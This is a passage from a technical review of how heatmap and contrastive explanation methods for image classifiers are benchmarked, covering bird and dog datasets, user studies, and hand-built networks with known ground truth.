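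Combining parts at random also avoids a common problem in real data, where features tend to occur together. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses a new version of the dataset in which each beak appears with one particular tail 70% of the time and with each of two others 15% of the time. A network's internal representation of a beak can then overlap with that of its usual tail, which makes it harder to test a concept such as "this beak" separately with TCAV.

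Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to medicine in *FunnyNodules*, using artificial images of nodules. They control the nodules' visible attributes and use a rule to determine the diagnosis from those attributes, so they can check whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason.

None of the FunnyBirds scores directly tests whether an explanation answers "why this bird and not a Fantail?" The correct answer for the bird in the example would be its eyes, feet and wings. This answer would score lower on completeness if the network also needs the beak or tail to rule out the other 48 classes. An experimenter could use the FunnyBirds rendering code to give the bird a Fantail's feet, changing nothing else, and measure the change in the difference between the two classes' logits. Repeating this for the eyes and wings would give a contrastive score for each part that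 distinguishes the two classes.

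## Photographs of similar bird species and dog breeds

Testers can't re-render a photographed bird with different feet, as they can with a FunnyBirds image, so they need other ways to find out what separates two species and whether a network used that difference. They can ask people to describe the difference, look it up in a dataset's notes on each species, hide pixels from the network, or check whether an explanation helps someone judge the network's answer.

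Much of this work uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with the birds' visual attributes and the locations of their parts.

### Describing a bird so that nobody takes it for another

*Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) introduced CUB-Justify, a dataset of descriptions people wrote to distinguish one bird species from another. Each person saw a photograph of one species, such as a rufous hummingbird, along with six photographs of a second species, such as the ruby-throated hummingbird, and a diagram of a bird's parts. They had to describe the first bird so that nobody would confuse it with the second species. The dataset has five descriptions for each of 3,161 combinations of a photograph, its species and a second species.

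The two species in a combination always share the last word of their common name, such as "hummingbird" or "warbler". Vedantam and colleagues dropped the pairs that people found too hard to tell apart. Dropping them makes the descriptions more reliable but removes the cases where explaining a classifier could teach people the most, as it did with the fly synapses.

The dataset's purpose was to score a program that writes such descriptions. The program learned from ordinary captions, which describe one bird without comparing it with anything. To make it contrastive, Vedantam and colleagues had it look for the sentence $s$ with the highest value of

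$$\log p(s \mid I, c_t) - (1-\lambda)\,\log p(s \mid I, c_d)$$

where $p(s \mid I, c)$ is the probability of the sentence given the image $I$ and the species $c$, $c_t$ is the correct species and $c_d$ is the other one. At $\lambda = 1$ the second term vanishes, and the program writes that the rufous hummingbird has a very long, pointed bill, which is true of many hummingbirds. At 0.5 or 0.7, words that suit both species lose their advantage, and the program mentions the red throat. If $\lambda$ is too low, the sentences break down into repetitions such as "green green green".

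Vedantam and colleagues scored the sentences by their overlap with the human descriptions, giving extra weight to informative phrases such as "red beak". The ordinary captions scored 12.3 and the contrastive ones 18.4. But a version given only the names of the two species, without the photograph, scored 16.1. A program can therefore score fairly well by stating the typical difference between two species, even if the bird in the photograph doesn't show it. In one case, the version without the photograph wrongly described a green kingfisher as having a red chest.

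Vedantam and colleagues wanted to explain the species to people, so the descriptions record what people notice and don't involve a classifier. A tester could use CUB's part locations to turn "red throat" into a region of the photograph, then check whether a heatmap marks that region. However, the network may have used a feature that nobody mentioned.

### Two blue birds with the same attributes

CUB's attribute lists have a similar weakness. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) searched the lists for the two most similar species and found the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. The two species' most likely attributes are identical, so the lists can't be used to tell them apart. Tao and Shokri found a difference on a birdwatching website, which describes the grosbeak's beak as bigger and heavier. CUB-Justify can't be used for this pair because a bunting and a grosbeak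 don't share a last name.

Tao and Shokri drew a small square around the beak in each photograph where it was visible and used the squares in training. Their procedure alternates between teaching the network the labels and making its internal features for the whole photograph resemble its features for the beak alone. They trained ten networks on the same 60 photographs. With labels only, pairs of networks gave the same answer on an average of 58.4% of the test photographs, where 50% would be chance. Adding the squares raised agreement to 87.0%.

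The low agreement without the squares suggests that the networks had picked up different cues or had learned very little. In either case, the beak would be the wrong ground truth for those networks' heatmaps, even though it distinguishes the species.

A male blue grosbeak has chestnut bars on its wings, which a male indigo bunting lacks, so a network might use the wing bars instead of beak size to tell the species apart. Tao and Shokri miss this difference when they call the two species visually identical apart from beak size.

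### Finer-CAM explains the difference between two logits

Wing colour also matters in the main example in *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compares the blue grosbeak with the grandala, another blue bird. For a photograph of a grosbeak, Grad-CAM's maps for the two species are almost identical, and both mostly mark the blue body.

If a linear layer turns the averaged feature maps into logits, Grad-CAM weights each feature map in proportion to the layer's weight connecting that map to the class. Two similar species have similar weights in this layer, so their Grad-CAM maps look alike.

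Finer-CAM explains the difference between the two logits, $y^c - \gamma y^d$, instead of the logit $y^c$ alone. The weights and the heatmap become

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^{c,d} A_k\Big)$$

where $A_k$ is the feature map of filter $k$, $\alpha_k^c$ and $\alpha_k^d$ are its Grad-CAM weights for the two classes, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The method needs no photograph of a grandala, only the classifier's weights for that class. It makes the same kind of subtraction as the contrastive captions, with $\gamma$ in place of $1-\lambda$.

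Suppose a body filter has a weight of 2 for both species, and a wing filter has a weight of 1 for the grosbeak and 0.2 for the grandala. With $\gamma = 1$, the body filter's weight becomes 0 and the wing filter's becomes 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the setting that Zhang, Gu and colleagues recommend, the weights become 0.8 and 0.88. Shared evidence therefore cancels completely only at $\gamma = 1$. The recommended map is a compromise between a pointwise and a contrastive explanation, and it also averages over three similar classes.

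Subtracting one finished heatmap from another would give a different result, because ReLU has already removed the negative values. If a spot counts 1 against the grosbeak and 3 against the grandala, it is blank on both maps, although it favours the grosbeak by 2. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisier results.

Wang and Wang published contrastive maps before Finer-CAM did. Finer-CAM's main contributions are a simple method that works with several versions of Grad-CAM and a test on five sets of similar classes.

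### Small gains on birds, cars, aircraft and fish

The five datasets are Birds-525 (525 species), CUB, and collections of car models, aircraft families and fish species. Zhang, Gu and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each dataset on top of CLIP, a network that links pictures and text.

One of their scores is the standard deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the probability of the target class. The lower the average probability, the better. They argue that this test ignores the similar class, so they added another score, the relative drop:

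$$\text{RD} = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

Here $p^c$ and $p^d$ are the probabilities of the target class and the most similar class, and the star marks their values after removing the top 5% of pixels. Suppose the network assigns 0.70 to grosbeak and 0.20 to grandala. If removing the wing bars changes these to 0.30 and 0.60, the relative drop is 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for Grad-CAM and the second is for Finer-CAM. The last column is the share of the heatmap that falls inside a box around the object.

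| Dataset | Relative drop | Deletion (lower is better) | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.079 → 0.076 | |
| CUB | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| Cars | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.561 → 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.039 → 0.039 | 0.608 → 0.614 |
| Fish | 0.177 → 0.193 | 0.037 → 0.039 | |

The gains in relative drop are small but consistent. Zhang, Gu and colleagues also applied Finer-CAM to two other versions of Grad-CAM and to a second image network, DINOv2. The relative drop at 5% rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, network and method. The deletion score hardly changed.

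Finer-CAM highlights pixels that raise one class's logit more than a rival's, and the relative drop measures almost the same thing, so some of the gain follows from the method's design. On Birds-525, the relative drop was 0.198 when the rival was the network's second choice, but 0.174 when it was the fourth choice, the same as plain Grad-CAM. Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that using the second choice directly optimises the score. The result does show that the maps depend on the rival class, since a map made to distinguish the target from the fourth choice shouldn't be especially good at distinguishing it from the second.

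They also suggest checking a classifier against CUB's attributes. They take the three attributes that differ most between two species, have CLIP locate them in the photograph, and see whether the classifier's map marks the same places. In one example the classifier mainly used the bird's crest, one of the three. This check could mislead for the bunting and the grosbeak, because their attribute lists barely differ.

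Finer-CAM didn't help in some cases where Grad-CAM had marked large areas outside the object. In these cases, the classifier had often given the wrong label as well. This is a serious limitation on CUB, where the CLIP-based classifier was right only 58.4% of the time.

### Explaining why the network got a bird wrong

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) deals specifically with misclassified photographs. Its method, FG-VCE, treats the network's last feature maps as a grid of cells. It weakens each cell and its surroundings in turn and measures how much the prediction worsens. It then replaces the most important cell with one from a pool of 20 correctly classified photographs, choosing a replacement that is similar to the old cell and raises the probability of the correct class. It repeats this until the network classifies the photograph correctly, up to a limit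 of 100 rounds.

The user gets two heatmaps. One marks the features that favoured the wrong species, and the other marks the replacements that favoured the right one. For a cactus wren that the network misclassified as a roadrunner, the first map marked the head and the second marked the area around the feet.

Requiring similar cells is sensible because an earlier method of this type often swapped unrelated patches on FunnyBirds, such as an eye for a neck. However, FG-VCE makes its swaps inside the network rather than generating a counterfactual image, so there is no finished picture to inspect. The altered grid may not match any possible photograph.

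The evidence for the method is mixed. On CUB with a ResNet-50, it scored 10.3 on deletion, compared with 18.6 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). On an insertion test, which starts from a blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, it scored 43.0 and Grad-CAM 36.4 (higher is better). With a VGG-16 on CUB, however, FG-CAM scored higher on insertion, 39.3 to 34.3. The ablation study lists the deletion score for the ResNet-50 on CUB as 9.27 instead of 10.27. Without the step that isolates each cell, the score was 10.14, so whether that step helps on this test depends on which number is right.

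Both tests follow the probability of a single class, so neither measures contrast. Zhang, Yin and Lee added their own score, but it multiplies by the total number of cells and divides by the number of marked cells, so by design it gives small maps higher values. They describe the explanations as easy for people to read but didn't test them on anyone.

### Scoring a contrastive heatmap

A simple way to score contrast is to measure how much the maps for two classes differ. This rules out an edge filter, but two maps can be very different and both wrong. A program that marked random pixels for each class would score well, and so would one that always marked the sky for "grosbeak" and the branch for "bunting". The score also penalises pointwise maps that are similar when they should be.

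Other scores measure how convenient an explanation is. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) explains why a network chose "teapot" over "vase" by listing concepts found in one picture but not in a similar picture of the other class. It scores the lists by their length and by whether the length stays the same when the picture is rotated or noisy, so a list can score well and still be wrong about the network. The typical list had about 17 entries when only the most relevant concepts were used, and about 100 when only the least relevant were used.

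Elisha and colleagues measure the effect on the network. They black out the highest-scoring pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the picture, and track the gap between the probabilities of the two classes. For a map that explains "why A and not B?", the score should be

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_B(x_\alpha) - f_A(x_\alpha)\big]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the picture without the top share $\alpha$ of its pixels, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities, and AUC is the area under the curve over all the steps. If the map found the evidence for A over B, removing it should put B ahead and make the score high.

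The published formula has $f_A - f_B$, which is the correct order for explaining why the network chose B over A, the question Elisha and colleagues attach to it. In their experiments, however, A is the predicted class and the maps explain why the network chose A. For those maps, the published order would give a better score to a method whose removed pixels left A's lead intact. Elisha and colleagues don't specify which order they used for their results.

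With the order shown here, Finer-CAM's relative drop at any given step equals $f_B - f_A$ plus the gap that A had at the start. This score and the relative drop therefore rank heatmaps identically for the same picture, pair of classes and share of removed pixels. In the grosbeak example, removing the wing bars gives a gap of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 in the grandala's favour. Removing the whole bird might reduce both probabilities to zero, for a gap of 0. The relative drops would be 0.80 and 0.50.

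Most of the bird is still visible when 5% of the pixels are removed, but hardly anything is left to distinguish at 90%, so the later steps test how the network reacts to a mostly black picture. Elisha and colleagues found similar trends when they replaced the removed pixels with blur and other fillings, which makes it less likely that the black pixels alone produced the result.

The researchers tested five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two vision transformers. They count ten methods, but IIA is on both lists, so only nine are distinct. The photographs came from three general collections, ImageNet, COCO and VOC. Class B was the runner-up from the same group of classes, such as "convertible" for a sports car.

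The ranking was the same on all three datasets and on both networks of each type. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, IIA scored 25.1, Grad-CAM 22.6, Score-CAM 22.1, SHAP 15.9 and integrated gradients 13.5. On the larger transformer, IIA came first with 20.1, and a version of Grad-CAM adapted to transformers came last with 12.5. Elisha and colleagues changed the methods where necessary to explain a difference between classes, so these scores are for contrastive versions.

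These numbers are weak evidence. If the experiments used the published order of terms, the ranking might have to be reversed. The scale is also unclear. Another of their scores averages the drop in probability over a group of at least five classes. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so this average can't exceed 20 on a percentage scale, yet the reported values run from 26 to 47. Their finding that questions about groups ("why a car?") are easier to explain than questions about single classes isn't well supported either, because averaging gives the two kinds of score different ranges.

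Elisha and two of his co-authors also helped to invent IIA. When IIA came only third on an older contrastive score, they took this as a sign that the older score was flawed. They also have independent objections to the older scores. For example, one score multiplies the two probabilities, so it depends on how likely class B was to begin with. But a method's rank can't validate the score used to evaluate that method. A random map and an edge filter would have been a better check, but the comparison includes neither.

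### Do heatmaps help people judge a dog breed?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked whether heatmaps help people catch a network's mistakes. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. About half of them worked with ImageNet photographs of all kinds and the rest with Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. The main results come from 320 people, each of whom answered 30 scored questions with one type of help:

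- the confidence score alone
- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the network's answer
- a map of the most eye-catching object, made by a program that knows nothing about the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours, meaning the training photographs of the predicted class that the network considers most similar

For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues used 150 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly, and 150 adversarial images, in which tiny deliberate changes to the pixels had caused a wrong label. They also sorted the photographs by difficulty. The network had labelled the easy ones correctly with high confidence or wrongly with low confidence. The hard ones were those where its confidence was misleading, because it was low for a correct label or high for a wrong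 one. On the medium ones, its confidence was around 50%.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The first two columns include adversarial images, and the last two cover only unaltered dog photographs.

| Help | ImageNet, all | Dogs, all | Dogs, label correct | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
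| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, the nearest neighbours helped people most, and Grad-CAM was no better than the confidence score. On the dog images, no explanation method beat the confidence score, and people who saw extremal perturbation or the nearest neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the score.

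The last two columns show that every group accepted more than half of the wrong labels, which is worse than chance. Most kinds of help made people accept more labels, whether right or wrong. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 77.9% of the correct labels and 60.5% of the wrong ones, a difference of 17 points. The difference was also 17 points with confidence alone and with the map that ignored the classifier, so the Grad-CAM heatmaps made people more trusting without making them any better at telling right from wrong. With the nearest neighbours, the difference fell to 13 points.

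This also explains a result that seems to favour the nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues estimated each group's accuracy on an ordinary mix of dog photographs, about 71% of which are easy and correctly labelled. A simple rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% would be right 81.1% of the time. Only people shown the nearest neighbours would do better, at 82.9%, while those shown heatmaps or confidence scores would do worse. Being more willing to accept labels raises accuracy when most of them are right. On the adversarial dogs, where every label was wrong, people shown only the confidence score did best.

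The difficulty of the photographs affected accuracy more than the type of help did. Every group was right on 73% to 78% of the easy dog photographs but on fewer than half of the hard ones. Grad-CAM compared best with the confidence score alone on the medium photographs, where accuracy was 58.1% against 52.4%. A heatmap might therefore be useful when the network is uncertain, but this is one favourable result among many comparisons.

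Nguyen and colleagues suggest that similar breeds are so hard because the heatmaps usually marked a broad area of the dog's body rather than a feature that identifies the breed. The nearest neighbours also often showed a breed that looked almost the same as the true one, so they seemed to confirm the wrong label. Participants who said they already knew the breed did no better, or only slightly better, than the others.

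Before each question, the study showed every participant a short definition and three typical photographs of the predicted class. This meant that even the confidence-only group saw example images, so the study measured only what the nearest neighbours added to them. All the heatmaps were pointwise and didn't show why the model chose one breed over another, so the results aren't evidence against Finer-CAM or other contrastive maps. A follow-up could show neighbours from the two most likely breeds side by side, or a contrastive map for that pair.

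A common shortcut is to score a heatmap by how well it lines up with a box around the object. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people did better with heatmaps that lined up well, and found almost no relationship (correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22). The "share inside the box" in the Finer-CAM results is a score of this type. A higher share means that less of the heatmap falls on the background, but it is a poor guide to whether the heatmap will help people.

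### Newer studies with birds and bees

Later studies have tried other kinds of help, with modest results. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) let people choose which parts of a bird the classifier should compare, and found that this doesn't always make people and the classifier more accurate together. In one case, a user's choice changed the wrong label, "indigo bunting", to the similar "lazuli bunting", which encouraged people to reject the wrong label. In another, it changed the correct label, "rufous hummingbird", to "Anna hummingbird", which made people more likely to reject the correct one. The classifier gave a chipping sparrow four labels in turn, all of them other sparrows.

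If redirecting the classifier changes its label, the decision is fragile, but the change doesn't show which label is right. With similar species, both labels can look plausible.

*CoProNN* (2024) explains a prediction with named concepts, in the form "concept X and Y, but not Z, so species A". People who saw these explanations tended to classify more accurately than people who saw only the prediction. In a survey of 34 participants, about 62% said they could follow the reasoning and about a quarter found it difficult. These results suggest that named concepts can help, as we would expect from the failure of unnamed concepts in Two4Two, but a trend in accuracy and a small survey are weak evidence.

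*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) examines whether people learn anything that lasts, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't. Participants sort photographs of three wild bee species on their own, then with the network's help, and then on their own again. Better sorting in the last round than in the first would mean that the explanation taught them a real difference between the species and didn't just persuade them to copy the network's label.

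The most recent designs come closer to the contrastive question. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people look at three examples each of Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, then classify ten photographs as one or the other and rate their confidence. One group sees only the network's label. Because there are only two options, the person and the network face the same choice, and a useful explanation has to distinguish those two species.

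*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with three methods that explain a bird's classification by its parts. In one task people judge whether a prediction is correct, and in the other they use the explanations to pick the correct prediction from several. The pilot had 33 people, who each answered three questions per method in each task, for a total of 99 answers per method per task. With a sample of that size, two methods would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The types of help in the dog study differed by at most 5 points, and detecting effects that small would take several hundred more answers per method.

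## Networks built by hand so that their reasons are known

The designers of a dataset know which feature defines each class, but a trained network may use a different feature to assign the same labels. Suppose every training picture shows either a grey square below a red bar or a grey disc below a blue bar. The designers want the network to learn the shapes, but it can label all of these pictures correctly using only the colour of the bar.

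A heatmap of the bar correctly shows what that network used, even though the task is to recognize the shape. A benchmark that treats the shape as the answer would give this heatmap the lowest possible score and give full marks to a heatmap of the shape, which the network ignored. The network's accuracy on similar pictures doesn't show which feature it used, because a network that used the shape would be just as accurate. Testing the network on a square with a blue bar would show which one it used.

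Real networks do learn such shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. When the positions no longer matched the classes, accuracy fell to chance. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), several features of simple shapes predicted the label equally well, but every type of network tested relied far more on colour than on the others. Without colour, the networks relied on size.

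Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the data and being true to the model applies here, but the difficulty is that nobody knows what the network used, whereas the dispute over suppressor variables is about what an explanation should show. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) introduces a method that can only be true to the data, since it estimates feature importance from a table of data and a model's predictions, without access to the model. If two models made the same predictions for different reasons, the method would have to give both the same explanation.

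### Perfect accuracy is not enough

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other had a disc in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. When the researchers split each picture in two, the network still classified both edge objects correctly, but only one of the two central objects.

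They conclude that the network ignored the central objects completely. The result doesn't quite prove this, because a network that used both objects but leaned towards one class could make the same mistake. It does show that a network can be perfectly accurate without needing everything the designers put in.

Benchmarks still assume that a highly accurate network uses the features planted in its images. Domeniconi and colleagues treated their planted shapes as the correct heatmap because the networks were so accurate. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) reduce the risk that this assumption is wrong. They alter a dataset, for instance by adding watermarks, so that a classifier can reach high accuracy only by using the alteration. High accuracy then shows that the network uses the watermark, but not which part of it.

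### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the network's weights themselves. Their main network classifies each picture by its most common colour, excluding the background. Each picture has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background. Each pixel in a patch is equally likely to be the patch's colour or the background grey.

A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The network first checks whether a number $x$ is greater than $i$:

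$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

With $i = 126$, for example, an $x$ of 130 gives 4 − 3 = 1, and an $x$ of 126 or less gives 0. Subtracting the check for "greater than 127" from the check for "greater than 126" leaves 1 only when $x$ is exactly 127. The network detects orange, which is (255, 127, 0), by combining three of these exact checks:

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\big)$$

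An orange pixel passes all three checks and gives 3 − 2 = 1. A pixel of any other colour fails at least one check and gives 0. Convolutional layers then add up these outputs for each colour, and the totals are the logits. If a picture has 100 orange pixels, 99 green, 80 blue and 60 pink, the logits are 100, 99, 80 and 60, and the answer is "orange".

The ground truth is 1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of the other three colours and 0 for the background. These values describe the competition between the totals, but here too, how well they fit depends on which output is being explained. In the example, deleting one green pixel would raise the probability of orange from 73% to 88%, while deleting a blue one would make no visible difference to that probability. Neither deletion would change the orange logit.

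Zhang and colleagues also gave the network a weakness by adding channels that respond to any colour other than the patch colours and the background. These channels disturb the totals unpredictably, which imitates how trained networks can react to unfamiliar pictures. Black activates them, although it looks almost the same as the background grey, (20, 20, 20).

### Which heatmap methods passed

The score combines precision, the share of a heatmap's importance that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, the share of the relevant pixels' importance that the heatmap captures. The combined score is

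$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and a method needs at least 0.5 to pass.

| Method | Condition | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Black reference image | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Background grey as reference | Pass |
| Occlusion | Covers areas with black | Fail |
| Occlusion | Covers areas with background grey | Pass |
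| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels separately | Fail |
| LIME | Patches from Felzenszwalb's method | Fail |
| LIME | Patches from Quickshift | Pass, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | Patches from SAM | Pass, also at 0.6 |
| Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation, IBA | Positive pixels only, softened ground truth | Pass |

Occlusion covers one small area at a time and measures the change in output. DeepSHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT. IBA adds noise inside the network to find the information its output depends on. Felzenszwalb's method, Quickshift and SAM divide a picture into regions.

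The most useful result is that a difference of 20 brightness levels in the reference image, barely visible to a person, determined whether integrated gradients and occlusion passed. Nobody knows which reference image is right for a trained network.

The reference may also explain DeepSHAP's trouble with signs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this trouble to the method, but the only reference they list in its settings is black. Black is the right reference for another hand-built network, which counts white pixels on a black background and gives the remainder after division by 30. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were both nearly perfect on that network, but it has no negative pixels, so it can't test whether they get signs right.

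The test is sometimes easy to pass. About half the pixels in the patches are relevant, so a map that marked all four patches evenly would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1. If signs don't count, its $F_1$ would be about 0.67, even though the map contains no information about the network. LIME's success with SAM may be largely due to SAM's ability to find the patches. Softening the ground truth helped Grad-CAM, because its maps are blurry, but it came last in a separate ranking of eight methods by $F_1$ on positive pixels.

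### Testing the deletion test

A hand-built network can also test the scores used on ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods by the ground truth and by three such scores: the deletion test, the insertion test and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' heatmap values. A rank correlation of 1 means that a score orders the methods exactly as the ground truth does. The published correlations don't match the values that result from applying the standard formula to the published rankings, and the table gives both, with the published ones first.

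| Score | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network | They have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 (recalculated: −0.36) | 0.42 (0.76) |
| Deletion | 0.47 (−0.19) | 0.61 (0.67) |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.81 (0.43) |

In both sets of figures, all three scores agree better with the ground truth without the disturbance. The comparison is rough because it covers only eight methods and the two columns use different versions of the ground truth (positive pixels on the left, all relevant pixels on the right). But it separates the effect of damaging a picture from the effect of a bad explanation, which Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't do with trained networks. Because the designers chose how strongly the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, the figures don't show how badly these scores mislead on real networks.

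### Networks made of logical rules

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional network out of logical rules. Its early layers detect small patterns, and its later layers check where those patterns are. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when a pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, a unit can compute "a and b" as $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and "not a" as $1-a$. For "a or b", it adds the two and caps the sum at 1. Images in one class have the pattern in exactly one of two places, and images in another have it in none of four places.

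They traced the class score back through these rules to find each pixel's contribution, then scored 14 methods on a scale from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients got 0.94 and input × gradient 0.90, while Grad-CAM got 0.46 and LIME 0.41. Grad-CAM marked every copy of a pattern, even in places the class rule ignores. When a missing pattern decided the class, no method fully showed it, a difficulty Disc-B was designed to expose.

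Building the network by hand removes any doubt about what it computes, but this ground truth also depends on choices about how to divide the credit. If both patterns in "a or b" are present, Brandt and colleagues give each of them half the credit, while a test that removes one part at a time, as FunnyBirds does, would give them none. For patterns that count towards a class, Brandt and colleagues' formula multiplies weights by pixel values, much as input × gradient does, which may favour that method and integrated gradients.

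In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extended the approach to a vision transformer. The team, from Groningen, Twente and TU Delft, presented the work in August 2026. They again found that some heatmaps marked every copy of a pattern when only some copies counted, and that some didn't show the role of an absence. The explanation methods also misrepresented non-linear relationships, and their accuracy differed between pixels that count for a class and pixels that count against it.

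### Unit tests for explanation methods

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test explanation methods the way programmers unit-test software, one small piece at a time. Each test pairs artificial data with a small hand-built network that does one thing, such as adding up weighted inputs or letting one input cancel another. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. The table gives the mean squared error of the explanations, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one.

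| Method | Weighted sum | One input cancels another | A zero that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.345 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.351 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 11.899 / 0.953 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.000 / 0.218 |
| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.000 / 0.247 |

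Errors are usually higher for the trained networks. The ground truth describes what these networks should have learned, but they made mistakes, so some of the "errors" may be accurate explanations of a flawed model. The higher errors therefore don't mean that the methods explain the trained networks worse.

Cancellation, where one input removes the effect of another, is the exception. In Lee and colleagues' example, a normal temperature usually means low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In the hand-built network, the cancelling input pushes a hidden unit to zero. The gradient there is also zero, so neither input gets any credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient rarely vanishes completely. Shapley value sampling, which tries many combinations of inputs, did about equally well on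 both networks.

Hand-built networks are particularly good at exposing software errors. In a test with inputs that had no effect on the prediction, DeepLIFT should have had an error of zero, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the logits. After they corrected this, the error was zero. On the trained networks, the uncorrected version had an error of only 0.002, which nobody would have noticed.

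The image tests in XAI-Units use trained networks, so the networks' reasons aren't known in advance. When backgrounds were unrelated to the class, about 95% of the importance in a convolutional network's heatmaps fell on the foreground shapes, compared with only about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background more, or the explanation methods may have been less accurate for it.

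### Is a hand-built network an easy case?

One objection to these tests is that nobody uses networks like these. Zhang and colleagues concede that theirs doesn't fully resemble a trained network, and Lee and colleagues concede that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. They reply that if a method fails in a simple, controlled case, there is no reason yet to trust it in a complicated one.

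Zhang and colleagues state the reply more precisely. Developers usually claim that a heatmap method works on a whole family of networks, and a single network in that family on which it fails refutes the claim. If the method passes on one network, that shows only that it worked on that network.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that a method works on every network. It is weaker as advice about a particular trained network, because a small hand-built network can be harder to explain than a trained one. The cancellation test is one example. The orange detector may be another, since it responds to exactly one of 16.7 million colours and its gradient is zero for almost all the others. A trained filter usually responds to similar colours too, which gives gradient methods more information to use. A failure on a hand-built network is therefore a reason to look for the same fault in trained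 networks, but not proof that it will appear there.

### Sixteen benchmarks without an agreed winner

Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 ways of testing image explanations against an artificial ground truth (SAIG, or synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth). Together, these benchmarks tested 32 explanation methods. The 16 include FunnyBirds but not AttributionLab or XAI-TRIS.

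In 12 of them, the designers train a network to detect something and assume that a correct explanation will lie inside what the network was trained to detect. AttributionLab disputes this assumption. In three others, the designers set the importance of each element in advance. Only FunnyBirds measures importance in the trained network itself.

Different methods score best on different benchmarks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find this worrying because such benchmarks are supposed to settle disagreements between explanation methods. They also point out that some methods never come first, which they read as a possible sign of unreliability. That inference is shaky because 13 of the 32 methods appeared in only one benchmark, while integrated gradients and Grad-CAM appeared in 11 each. The benchmarks don't necessarily contradict each other either, since they use different networks, and on FunnyBirds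 a method's score could change a great deal from one network to another.

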